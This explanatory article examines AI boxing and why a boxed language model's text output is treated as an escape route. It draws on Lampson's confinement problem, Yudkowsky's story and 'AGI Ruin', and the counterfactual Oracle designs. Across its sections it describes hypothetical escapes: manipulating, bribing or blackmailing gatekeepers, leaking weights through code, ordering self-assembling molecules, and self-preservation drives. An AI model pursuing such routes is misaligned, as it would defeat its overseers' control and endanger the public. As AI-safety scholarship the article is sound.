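# Why a boxed language model's free text output is treated as a form of escape

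## Boxes, output channels and the meanings of escape

AI boxing means running an AI system in isolation, so that it can affect the world only through channels its operators have chosen. The idea belongs to AI safety, the study of how powerful AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Boxing is meant to let researchers test a system before they know whether it is safe. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, use "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" interchangeably. They propose boxes for testing and development, not as a long-term solution.

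A box needs some opening for the AI inside to be useful, and that opening is usually a text channel. In the version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, argued against in 2002, the AI sits in sealed hardware with one communications channel to its programmers. Yudkowsky and others hold that this channel is already a way out for a sufficiently capable system, because people act on what they read. The worry extends even to a system that only answers questions. Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, an entry in an online reference work for AI safety researchers, warn that putting "strings of text in front of humans poses some risk".

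An output channel is any path by which the system's output reaches people or machines outside the box. Some channels are narrow, such as a choice between yes and no, while others carry any text the system writes. The gatekeeper is the person who reads the output and can release the system. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) describes an Oracle as a boxed system that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical system far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, including predicting how people will behave.

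### What sits in the box

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a vast body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. It consists essentially of a long list of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as layers of small processing units, where each connection between units has a strength, or weight. When the model makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The term "parameters" covers the weights and some other learned numbers. Anyone who has the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model.

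A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are characters, pieces of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token of English averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. To write an answer, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A page of prose takes several hundred rounds, and the model's weights stay the same throughout.

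A language model only produces tokens, whether or not it is boxed. When a coding agent deletes a file, the model writes a command as text, and ordinary software around the model runs it. Boxing removes that software, or at least keeps it from reaching anything outside, but a reader can still carry out what the text proposes. Bengio and colleagues define sandboxing, a related and common engineering practice, as restricting a system's ability to "directly affect the external world". The dispute over text is about the indirect effects this definition leaves out.

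### The confinement problem

Computer scientists studied a version of this problem long before language models existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives private data to a "service", a program owned by someone else. The service might do its job but also pass the data to its owner. To confine the service, the customer must ensure that it "cannot transmit information to any other program except its caller".

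Lampson listed ways for the data to leak. The service can write to a file in its owner's directory. It can open and close a file that the owner's program is also trying to open, so that "locked" and "unlocked" spell out ones and zeros. It can vary how heavily it loads the machine, and the owner, running another program at the same time, can read the slowdowns as a signal. He sorted such paths into three categories:

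- Storage channels are places where the service can write and an outsider can read, sooner or later.
- Covert channels are things that nobody meant to carry information at all, such as the load on the system.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to have. Lampson's example was the bill, since the owner must get a copy and the service can encode data in it.

Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill cuts the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". Closing it completely requires what he called masking, in which the customer rather than the service determines what goes into the channel. Customers would then write their own bills, which he admitted looks absurd at first. He pointed out that industrial purchasing works much this way, with the vendor publishing the terms and the customer computing the sum.

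Yampolskiy (2011) applied the confinement problem to AI in *Leakproofing the singularity*. The problem's categories of channel transfer readily. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy explains that a text terminal is a legitimate channel, whereas an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan could use it as a covert channel by sending signals in Morse code.

A boxed language model differs from the programs Lampson considered in which channel is hard to close. Steven Lipner, answering Lampson in 1975, concluded that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones seemed to require an unreasonable loss of performance, according to lecture slides from Purdue University that summarize his paper. With a boxed language model, the legitimate channel is the hard one to close. Operators can unplug the network and take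 away the fan controls, but they cannot close off the answer, because they are running the system to get it. Masking fails for the same reason, since a person who could determine the answer beforehand would not need to ask.

Lampson's definition also exempts the caller, so nothing the service tells its own customer counts as a leak. In the AI case, the caller is the person at risk. A closer parallel is an injury that Lampson named and then set aside, that the service "may not perform as advertised". He saw no general technical solution to it short of certifying the program. He noted that the customer would at least have the incorrect output as evidence, but this helps only if the customer can tell that the output is incorrect.

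One of Lampson's rules can be stretched to cover the gatekeeper. He wrote that if a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the second program must be confined too. If a human reader takes the place of the second program, the operators must either trust the reader not to act on the system's behalf or confine the reader as well.

Twenty years after Lampson, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge published the worry that a confined machine's answers could help it escape. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) responded to Eric Drexler's argument that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He compared the machine to a person shut in a house, with only limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. Over some years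 of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

At that ratio, a decade of the prisoner's thought takes about five minutes on the masters' clock, which is why the image is persuasive. But the ratio also works against the prisoner. A master who takes one minute to reply keeps him waiting nearly two years, so he has plenty of time to plan but very little to learn from. Vinge also assumed that advice capable of freeing the prisoner exists and that the prisoner wants to leave, which are the two claims most in need of argument.

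### Four things called escape

People use the word "escape" for at least four different events:

1. Somebody or something copies the model's weights to a computer outside the box, where the model can run beyond its operators' reach.
2. The system acts on outside computers without permission, for instance by breaking into a server. The weights may never move.
3. The system stays where it is, but its words lead people or machines outside to do what serves its ends. This is escape by influence.
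4. Text from the system causes another system, or a person, to take up its aims or dispositions. This is goal transfer, and whether it happens is an empirical question of its own.

Copying the weights out and acting on outside computers are both technical escape, and computer security has tools against both, including firewalls, disconnected networks and monitoring. Babcock and colleagues similarly distinguish hacking, which an advanced AI might use to escape through flaws in the software around it, from social manipulation, which it could use on the staff.

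A system can have plenty of contact with the world even if it lacks the means for technical escape. Bengio and colleagues note that a customer-service chatbot lacks the opportunities to copy its weights to outside computers that a system with access to cloud computing has. But they also list personalised conversations with a chatbot, along with internet connections and software tools, among the channels through which an AI system can affect the world.

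Influence can also be a step towards technical escape. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) observe that even in a box with no technical flaws, "the AI can affect the world through its answers." The system might feign benevolence, bribe or blackmail its controllers, or give answers whose distant consequences lead to its release. In their mathematical model, at least one possible output leads to escape, and escaping earns the system its highest reward, so any competent system picks that output. They assume that such an output exists so that a design that survives this worst case will also be safe in milder ones. They concede that nobody knows how easy it is to manipulate people through answers.

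However, a system can escape by influence without being released. If it gets a company to buy a certain stock, or a laboratory to run a certain experiment, it has affected the outside world while still in its box. It can do this through persuasion, manipulation or correct advice, so the reader doesn't have to be fooled. Bengio and colleagues distinguish persuasion, which changes beliefs by communication and may consist of good arguments, from manipulation, which works without the person's full awareness.

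Because the definition is so broad, its requirement that the effects serve the system's ends is important. Without it, a weather forecast that led people to carry umbrellas would count as an escape.

### The size of a model and the size of a text

Smuggling the model itself out in pieces looks hopeless with ordinary text, because the model is so much larger. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, or one terabyte. A million words of English come to about 1.33 million tokens at OpenAI's rate, or some 5.3 million characters. At one byte per character, that is about 5.3 megabytes, or 6 rounded up.

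| | Size |
|---|---|
| Weights, one trillion parameters at one byte each | about 1,000,000 megabytes |
| One million words of English | about 6 megabytes |

The weights are thus about 170,000 times larger. Sending them through the channel would take as many characters as there are in about 170 billion words, which a gatekeeper reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would need roughly 1,300 years to read. The text would also be gibberish, so a gatekeeper would probably notice something was wrong on the first page.

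The comparison is weaker for a system that serves the public than for a boxed model with one reader. If a hundred million users each receive a thousand words a day, the daily output is 100 billion words, or about 600 gigabytes, which is in the same range as the size of the weights. But to leak the weights this way, the system would have to output them instead of useful answers, or hide small parts of them in readable prose at a far slower rate, and someone would have to collect the pieces.

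A short text can still lead to a technical escape. If the system writes a few kilobytes of code and an operator runs it on a networked machine, the code might open a connection through which the weights could leave. The weights would then travel over the network, and the text would serve only to get the operator to run the code.

The claim that unrestricted text is already an escape is therefore about the text's effects, which cannot be measured by counting bytes. The word "yes" takes up only three bytes, but it may lead a company to build a factory.

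### Why a system might seek influence

The usual reason for expecting a boxed system to use its answers in this way is instrumental convergence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the thesis that an agent with a strong enough drive towards its goals will usually try to keep itself running, gather resources and stop people from interfering, since these steps help with nearly any goal. A system whose only goal is to prove theorems, for example, will prove more of them with more computers, and none once somebody switches it off. The same holds if the goal is to forecast prices or design bridges. People outside the box control both the computers and the switch, so a system with nearly any lasting goal has a reason to influence them, and its means of doing so is the output channel.

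Some reject this premise, at least for language models. A program trained to continue text may have no lasting goals, and behavior that looks like scheming may imitate schemers in its training data. Similarly, Uuk and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the models in the experiments on strategic deception pursued a goal or matched a pattern encouraged by the artificial set-up.

Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies on eight properties that would matter for a loss of human control, and judged that the evidence overall makes such a loss "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Self-preservation and persuasion each received that grade, based on few studies, narrow experiments or both. The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. Uuk and colleagues stress that weak evidence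 does not refute the theoretical argument.

Babcock and colleagues, who call the thesis "basic AI drives", accept that it may be false but recommend planning for it as a kind of upper bound on the difficulty of containment. That is sensible for someone designing a box, but it does not help in judging whether a given model's text amounts to an escape, because a model with no goals of its own cannot escape by influence, even if it gives a harmful answer.

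## Yudkowsky's case that an output people read is already a way out

Yudkowsky's main texts on boxing run from 2008 to 2025, and his argument changes over that period. The early version depends on how much faster and smarter the AI is than the people guarding it. The latest, which he wrote with his colleague Nate Soares, depends more on why people would run a boxed system at all. They want it to invent things for them, and they have to follow its instructions to get the inventions. Readers often merge these arguments, though they rest on different premises and call for different defenses.

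### Humanity in the box

In *That Alien Message*, a short story from 2008, Yudkowsky puts the reader in the boxed AI's position. The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and people as capable as Einstein are common. One night, stars across the galaxy start to change brightness, one star each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. Some brighten and others dim, so the changes encode ones and zeros. The changes stop after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits, which form a picture 512 cells wide and 256 high, with 32 bits per cell. A new picture arrives every ten years.

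One picture holds about half a megabyte, as much as the plain text of a 100,000-word novel. The world's physicists have a decade to study each picture, and they work out that they are looking at objects in five-dimensional space. The second picture shows that the objects move, and after the third the physicists have to correct their equations for how that motion changes. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

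Thousands of years later, people realize that the senders are trying to teach them the word "rock". The senders are a rather dim species in another universe, and the human universe is a simulation on one of their computers. Humanity, in other words, is the AI in the box. It escapes in four steps:

1. People learn the senders' psychology by talking with them, pretend to be stupid, and persuade them to grant internet access.
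2. They work out how the senders' network operates and break into computers on it.
3. They read the senders' physics papers, learn to predict how the senders' equivalent of proteins folds into shape, and design molecular machines in simulation.
4. They send disguised orders to laboratories that make such molecules, and pay a stranger to mix the vials that come in the mail. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better machines.

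Persuading the senders is escape by influence, and breaking into their computers is technical escape. The mail-order step is influence again, because even with free access to the network, the prisoners can't act physically in the senders' world and need a stranger to do it for them.

The escape takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans they hold prisoner. The prisoners are therefore about 60 billion times faster than their guards, whereas Vinge's prisoner was only a million times faster. The senders take half an hour to grant internet access, which gives humanity some 3.5 million years to choose its words. Apart from their speed, the prisoners are just clever people, so most of their advantage is time, and no language model has a time advantage close to that large.

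As the author, Yudkowsky also decides that the guards suspect nothing, that molecular machines of this sort are possible, and that the plan works. The story therefore shows how an escape through conversation might happen, but it isn't evidence of how likely one is. A reader asked in the comments for a proof of concept. Yudkowsky replied that if an AI could pass such a test, either somebody had already solved the problem of giving it good goals or everyone was as good as dead. His warning is fair, but it also means that nobody can safely test the claim on an AI that capable, so people have to judge it from weaker systems and from the argument itself.

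### A superintelligence and a falling apple

Midway through the story, Yudkowsky argues that not even Einstein came close to using evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple. One obvious precaution when boxing a system is to tell it as little as possible, but if he is right, even a few messages might reveal a lot about the person reading its replies.

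The claim has some serious mathematics behind it. On average, one bit of evidence can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so *n* bits could in principle pick out one possibility among 2<sup>n</sup>. Yudkowsky's yardstick is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of reasoning that no real computer could carry out in full. It considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and gives more weight to short programs. If a hypothesis takes a program of *L* bits, its weight after some data come in is proportional to

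2<sup>−L</sup> × (the probability that the hypothesis gave to those data)

A physical theory that takes 8,000 bits to write down starts with a tiny weight, but 8,000 bits of relevant evidence could make up for that. One of the story's pictures contains about 500 times as many bits.

But the evidence has to be relevant, and Yudkowsky himself lists two exceptions. A redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version would, and a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who blogs as titotal argues in effect that almost everything in a video of an apple fits these exceptions. Once the system has seen 20 frames of a steady fall, the next frame adds very little information.

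Under Newton's law, masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly approach each other, which if anything counts against the law. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, titotal puts the attraction at about two trillionths of a newton, some ten billion times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. (The post understates the resulting movement as a tenth of a nanometre instead of a nanometre, but a webcam couldn't detect either.) Henry Cavendish did measure the force between two balls, but he needed a purpose-built balance, a 160-kilogram ball and a cage to keep out the wind.

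Solomonoff's formula gives another way to state this objection. The rule "everything in view speeds up downwards at the same rate" predicts the frames about as well as general relativity does. If the rule's program is 1,000 bits shorter than general relativity's, the rule is 2<sup>1000</sup> times more likely after three frames, and that ratio is the same after three million. titotal makes the point by opening the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, and asking readers how a superintelligence might get general relativity out of them. Both pictures are in fact computer graphics, and the software that made them contains neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

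The critic, titotal, seems to be right about the apple. In Yudkowsky's defense, he said only that the system would consider relativity, not that it would believe it, and mathematicians did invent the geometry behind Einstein's theory before he needed it. But as titotal points out, a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the right equations. Producing them matters only if the system has learned something it can use.

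A better reply is that the argument about boxes doesn't depend on the apple. A language model doesn't have to deduce human beings from a few frames of video, because its developers have trained it on a vast amount of human writing, including physics textbooks and advice on how to persuade people. A terabyte of text holds about as much data as two million of the story's pictures. titotal concedes that no real system would have nearly as little data as the one in the post, and doubts that its limits will reassure anyone. Even in the story, the prisoners learn how to handle their guards mainly by talking to them. An early commenter had already explained why they would need to do so. Any number of alien species could have filmed a falling rock, so the video reveals almost nothing about the psychology of whoever made it.

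Part of the criticism still holds. Some conclusions require particular observations, and sometimes equipment built to make them. This is a serious problem for the molecular machines, which the prisoners design in simulation before the stranger mixes anything. It is less of a problem for persuasion, because the system can make observations through conversation. It can try a remark, read the reply and adjust, although the guard sees every attempt.

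AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* describes a related limit. In a chaotic system, small unknown differences grow until any detailed forecast fails, and intelligence cannot recover the missing information. If human affairs are chaotic in this way, a single message meant to set off a long chain of events is a gamble for any author, however clever. A long conversation suffers less from this because its author can correct course along the way.

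### What an answering system aims at

Three months after the story, in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky discussed the proposal to build an Oracle, a system that only answers questions. People kept telling him that such a system wouldn't need any goals. He replied that it would need them to decide how to think. Very few of the texts a system could produce are good answers to a hard question. To find one, the system must choose what to learn, which methods to try and which lines of thought to drop. Yudkowsky thinks people overlook this because answering a question often feels effortless. Somebody who tells a friend that it is 7:30 relies on a watch they bought to tell the time and on skills they have had since infancy, even though they don't seem to be pursuing a goal.

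Finding a good answer almost certainly takes this kind of aiming, which Yudkowsky calls optimization, but that doesn't imply the system has goals for what happens after it answers. A chess program also searches an enormous space for a good move, and nobody expects it to try to influence its opponent outside the game.

Yudkowsky mentions one way that wanting to answer questions could lead a system to act on the world. It might fill the universe with tiny users who ask tiny, easy questions. It would do this only if it valued future questions. A system that aimed only to give the best answer to the current question would have no use for tiny users. This risk therefore depends largely on which of these aims training produces, if it produces either.

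As a fallback, some supporters of the Oracle proposed assigning infinite negative value to any effect the system had on the world other than its answers. Yudkowsky pointed out that thinking is itself a physical process. Even a spinning hard drive exerts a slight gravitational pull on everything around it. The system would therefore incur the infinite penalty whatever it did, and the rule would give it no reason to prefer one action to another. He argued that "just answer questions" is easy to say in English but hard to specify for a machine, though he didn't conclude that building an Oracle was impossible.

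He also thought the strength of the box didn't matter, because "human beings are not secure systems". People often fail to resist even other people, he wrote, and nobody can download a security patch for the brain. Elsewhere in *Dreams of Friendliness* he worried that, even without manipulation, people with a superintelligent Oracle would be using powers that no human could have invented, just as politicians can launch nuclear weapons that they could not have invented. This is an early form of the argument he later made with Soares.

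Yudkowsky returned to the question of goals in September 2021, in an online discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. They debated whether a system could be much better than people at understanding the world and yet much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Ngo thought it could. He expected that an AI could become superhuman at proving theorems without having any aims about the outside world, and he took GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released in 2020, as some evidence for this.

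Yudkowsky answered that "every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world", whatever the programmers call the task. This reply is weak on its own, because even the reading of a thermometer, which has no aims, has outcomes. But he supported it by arguing that the methods a mind needs to solve very hard intellectual problems are largely the same ones it would need to get its way in the world, much as an AI that is good at driving red cars would need little change to drive blue ones.

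He also made an exception for systems that only have to produce proofs a machine can check. He thought that a fairly shallow mind might manage this, and that building one without dangerous goals would plausibly be a lot easier. One design for a narrow output channel is based on this idea. Science worried him more, because people have to understand and judge the results, and the system has to form hypotheses about the real world. It may also have to plan experiments, which means searching for actions that have particular consequences. Relying on human judgment reintroduces the risk from readers, because the system could exploit their hopes and fears, which a proof-checking program doesn't have.

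### How *AGI Ruin* describes the channel

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists 43 arguments for why artificial general intelligence (AGI) is likely to kill everyone. AGI is roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work. The list is on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. Four of the arguments apply directly to the output of a boxed system.

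In item 2, Yudkowsky thinks that a system with sufficiently great cognitive powers and "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" would have little trouble becoming powerful enough to do without human infrastructure. His example is the mail-order step again, now with real companies. The system emails DNA sequences to firms that will send back proteins, and bribes or persuades somebody to mix them in a beaker. This system already has internet access, so the example illustrates what a system might do after getting out more than how a reader might let it out.

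Yudkowsky doesn't define "medium-bandwidth", and the number of bytes may not be a good guide to the risk. For example, the DNA code for a protein of 300 amino acids takes 900 letters, which is less than half a page.

Item 3 of *AGI Ruin* lists systems that developers would have to get right on the first try, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. One is any system that is "smart enough to treat humans as manipulable machinery" and has a two-way channel to people, authorized or not, even if it has no access to the internet or a laboratory.

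Developers often train a model by having people rate its outputs, then adjusting it to produce more of what they liked. In item 10, Yudkowsky argues that this can't work for a system that is already lethally dangerous, since its outputs might deceive or kill the raters. He adds that "being able to produce outputs that humans look at" is probably enough for a system much smarter than people to find its way out. If he is right, every rater in effect faces the same danger as a gatekeeper, and the output channel opens well before anybody decides to release the model. He thinks the danger is greater if developers have trained the system on terabytes of internet text than if they have somehow kept it ignorant of where it came from.

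In item 36 Yudkowsky explains why he expects the reader to lose. Someone from the thirteenth century who was shown the correct design of an air conditioner still wouldn't see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics they don't know. People also understand their own minds poorly, and he mentions optical illusions, hypnosis and psychosis as signs of how strangely a mind can behave. A superintelligence might therefore win by a strategy that would make no sense to its victim even if they could see every step.

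The comparison assumes a lot. An air conditioner works for anyone who builds it correctly, but a written message may fail because its reader can stop reading, wait a week or ask a colleague. Optical illusions show that minds fail in odd ways, but they don't show that written words can make a wary person unlock a door. Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence might not beat a person at something as simple as tic-tac-toe. His conclusion that "AI-boxing can only work on relatively weak AGIs" is also narrower than people sometimes remember, since it allows that boxes might work on weaker systems. Elsewhere in *AGI Ruin* he argues that people cannot judge a superintelligence's plans by inspecting them, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

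*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) gives responses to the list from eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Items 2 and 36 were among those they agreed with most. One member said that item 2 depends heavily on the words "sufficiently high". Another thought that a text-only channel would probably be enough for a takeover if the system used it to advise many people who tended to defer to it, and if developers weren't careful, but doubted the mechanism Yudkowsky had in mind. The scenario of many trusting readers seems closer to how people use language models than that of one suspicious gatekeeper.

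The only published comment on item 10 disagrees with it about how to train a dangerous system, not about whether the system's outputs are safe to read. The team also warned that people often accepted a statement but disagreed about how much risk it implied. The survey is therefore decent evidence that safety researchers at a leading laboratory took the claim about channels seriously, but weak evidence that the claim is true.

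### Alice

Yudkowsky and Soares make the most recent version of the argument in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think developers won't box their systems, and argue that boxing wouldn't help even if they did.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would do no harm if its computers were buried under a dozen metres of concrete and nobody ever went near them. But it would also do no good, and nobody would bother to build it, because people want AI to do things like cure cancer or invent new technology. If the operators instead let the system talk to one person, Alice, she has to act in the world to turn its words into a new technology. Since no human could have invented the technology alone, she will take many of these actions without fully understanding them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that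 Alice then serves as the system's "arms and legs".

Suppose Alice asks for a drug and receives a recipe. She makes the drug and tests it, and it cures the disease. She can't rule out that it also has another effect ten years later that none of her tests would detect. She followed the recipe for much the same reason people take what their doctor prescribes, and nobody flattered or threatened her.

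Yudkowsky and Soares complain that people often take this argument as a claim that a smart enough AI could manipulate even the most paranoid gatekeeper. They think it likely could, and in a footnote Yudkowsky recalls a role-play in which he talked his way out of an imaginary box. But they say their more general point is that a boxed system is useless if it can't affect the world, and that letting it affect the world removes the safety the box provided.

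### Two arguments, premise by premise

Yudkowsky doesn't set out either argument as a list of premises, but it helps to do so. The manipulation argument concludes that a boxed system can get a reader to act on its behalf:

| Premise | Does it need superintelligence? | Does it need goals? | Does it hold for today's models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The system has ends that people outside the box could further. | No | Yes | Disputed |
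| 2. Somebody reads its output and is free to act on it. | No | No | Yes |
| 3. Some text would lead that reader to act against the operators' wishes. | No | No | Probably, for some readers and some acts |
| 4. The system can find that text before anyone stops it. | Probably, if the reader is a wary gatekeeper | No | To some degree, depending on the reader |

The usefulness argument concludes that a system can further its own ends through people who are simply using it as they intended:

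| Premise | Does it need superintelligence? | Does it need goals? | Does it hold for today's models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People run the system to get results that they could not easily produce themselves. | No | No | Often |
| 2. To use the results, somebody takes steps whose effects they don't fully understand. | Only if no human expert could understand them | No | Often |
| 3. The system chooses those steps. | No | No | Often |
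| 4. It chooses them partly for ends that its users don't share. | No | Yes | Disputed |
| 5. It can find steps that deliver the result and also serve those ends, without anyone noticing. | Probably, if experts check the steps | No | Perhaps, if nobody checks |

Both arguments require the AI to have goals. Yudkowsky and Soares take this for granted because they are discussing a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Whether today's models have goals of their own is disputed, so this premise is in doubt for them.

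The other premises of the usefulness argument are much more ordinary. Anyone who asks a model for a long program and runs it without reading it is already in Alice's position. They may be protected only because another programmer could read the code and say what it does. No one could do that if the result were beyond every human expert. Superintelligence matters to the argument because it limits what people can check, and the model doesn't need to be unusually persuasive.

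Operators therefore need different safeguards against manipulation and against dangerous designs. If they fear manipulation, they can choose a stubborn gatekeeper, require several people to agree before anyone acts, or keep conversations short. These measures would help little with Alice's drug, because even a committee of stubborn chemists would have wanted the cure and made it from a recipe that worked. Better ways to test designs would help the chemists, but would do little for a gatekeeper whom the system has talked into skipping the tests.

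The two arguments overlap if Alice asks whether the drug has other effects and the system lies to her. But it may not need to lie, because she may never think to ask.

The step from Alice to the general conclusion is the weakest part of the usefulness argument. The premises show that useful output gives a system some influence, but not that any influence removes all safety. Many cases fall between a block of concrete and an assistant who builds whatever the system describes, including Yudkowsky's own exception for machine-checkable proofs.

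Yudkowsky answers this in item 5 of *AGI Ruin*, where he calls it the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff. He says a developer can restrict an AI to harmless tasks, but that won't stop a less careful developer from building a dangerous one six months later. This claim is about competition between developers, so it could be true even if the restricted box were perfectly safe. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* lists it among the items that most divided the team. One of the members who disagreed thought narrow AI could help people cooperate. If so, operators could settle for less than Alice's miracle drug, and would need to work out how much output a box can release before the people outside are no longer safe.

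## The case for boxes with narrow output channels

Some researchers think free text is dangerous and that operators should therefore allow less of it. A system that can only answer yes or no can do little to flatter, bribe or instruct anyone. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined this and other precautions in *Thinking inside the box*. They turned to Oracles because making a superintelligence safe in general had "proven to be considerably harder than expected".

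In a shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong admitted that an Oracle might still trick its users, or become so important to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off. He thought boxing was worthwhile anyway. A system that doesn't control a factory has far fewer physical ways to escape. Boxing also makes the designers' job easier, because people who disagree about almost everything else can agree that a safe Oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. Libertarians and communists, by contrast, would want to give different values to an AI built to act on its own.

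People who agree that a model should answer accurately can still disagree about which accurate answer it should give. A question about tax policy has many accurate answers, each leaving out different things, and libertarians and communists would prefer different ones. Limiting the model to a short list of permitted answers leaves less to disagree about.

Armstrong suggested limiting the Oracle to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which would slow any attempt at social engineering. But every further question gives the system another chance to pass on part of a hidden message, and even short answers could push human development in a direction that suits it. He also recommended resetting the Oracle after each run to prevent some kinds of long-term planning.

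Another of his precautions is to ask only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time, and to check a random sample of a thousand answers thoroughly. The operators must choose the sample after the Oracle has answered, since it might behave well only on questions it expects them to test. This check would probably catch ordinary errors. If 0.3 percent of the answers were wrong, the sample would contain no errors only about one time in twenty. But a single harmful answer may be enough to defeat the purpose of the box, and a system that gave one in 10,000 would pass the check about nine times out of ten.

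Armstrong saw the most room for progress in the Oracle's motivation. He mentioned that the Oracle might be made indifferent to how its answers affect people, and he later worked out a version of this with O'Rourke.

### Two ways to block the escape

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which at least one output, *e*, gets the Oracle released and earns it the highest reward. Ordinary outputs only end the episode, the period over which the Oracle collects reward.

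A designer can make *e* worthless to the Oracle or remove it from the list of possible outputs. The low-bandwidth Oracle relies on removing it, whereas the counterfactual Oracle relies on making it worthless and so needs no limit on how much it writes.

### The counterfactual Oracle

If the operators switch the Oracle off before anyone reads its answer, nothing that the answer causes can earn it any reward. It then has no reason to manipulate its readers, but also no reason to give them a good answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke restore that reason with a lottery:

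1. The Oracle gives an answer, *o*, to a question about some quantity *F* that people can measure later, such as a share price in three months.
2. A random draw decides whether an "erasure" happens. The chance is small.
3. If no erasure happens, the Oracle gets zero reward and the operators shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.
4. If an erasure happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the true value of *F* and rewards the Oracle according to how close it came.

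In symbols, the reward is

*R*′ = *I*<sub>E</sub> × *R*

where *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and *R* is a score for accuracy. The score has to make honesty the best policy, and one that does is −(*F* − *o*)², the squared error with a minus sign. Suppose the share price will be either 10 or 20, with equal probability. An Oracle that answers 15 is off by 5 either way and scores −25. If it answers 10, it scores 0 or −100, for an average of −50. More generally, the expected score is

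−(variance of *F*) − (mean of *F* − *o*)²

The Oracle can't affect the variance, so its best answer is the mean. Because it is scored only in erasures, it should give the mean for a world in which nobody sees the answer. The answer is therefore "counterfactual", meaning that it describes what would happen if the Oracle gave no answer.

The size of the erasure probability doesn't change which answer is best, but the Oracle must not be able to influence the draw. Under this score, the Oracle gets zero or less when its answer is erased and always gets zero when its answer is read. An Oracle that could tamper with the draw would prevent erasures, so it would have no reason to be accurate.

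Armstrong and O'Rourke add two rules for the operators. First, they must ask only questions whose answers the automated system can grade even when nobody has read them. For example, they can ask "Will this treatment work?" only if somebody tests the treatment when an erasure occurs. Second, after an erasure, they must not put the same question to another Oracle. If they did, the first Oracle would be predicting a world in which people had read the second Oracle's answer, and the design depends on nobody having read any Oracle's answer.

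These rules exclude much of what people want from a language model. An Oracle could estimate the chance that a given drug will pass a trial, but it couldn't earn its reward by inventing a drug, because someone would have to read its answer to make the drug. Feedback is also scarce. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the operators must ask 100,000 questions to get 1,000 graded answers, and they never see those 1,000.

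### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a toy problem, using a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. The network had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw its predictions, the first company earned 25, the second 24, and so on down to zero. If investors and customers saw a prediction, the company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the prediction, so the prediction partly fulfilled itself.

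Suppose a company would have earned 6. The network predicts 6, people read the prediction, and the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The prediction would have been right if nobody had read it. Over training, the network's error on erased predictions fell to zero, but its error on published predictions did not. The same formula gives a perfectly trained network an average squared error of about 19 on published predictions.

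An ordinary Oracle, graded on what happens after publication, would instead look for a prediction that comes true once people have read it. For this company that number is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The forecast would be perfectly accurate, and it would have raised the company's profit by three-quarters without deceiving anyone. The counterfactual Oracle gives up this accuracy so that its score doesn't depend on what its readers do. It loses no accuracy when it predicts an eclipse, because a forecast can't affect one. Its forecast of a bank's solvency could turn out badly wrong, because a published warning might start a run on the bank.

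The experiment shows that the reward teaches the intended answer. Because the network could not escape and had no concept of readers, the experiment does not show that the reward restrains a system capable of manipulation.

### The low-bandwidth Oracle

The other design gives the Oracle a list of permitted answers, chosen so that none of them could lead to its release. In the extreme case the list is "yes" and "no". This is close to what Lampson called masking, because the customer writes every possible message and the system only selects one.

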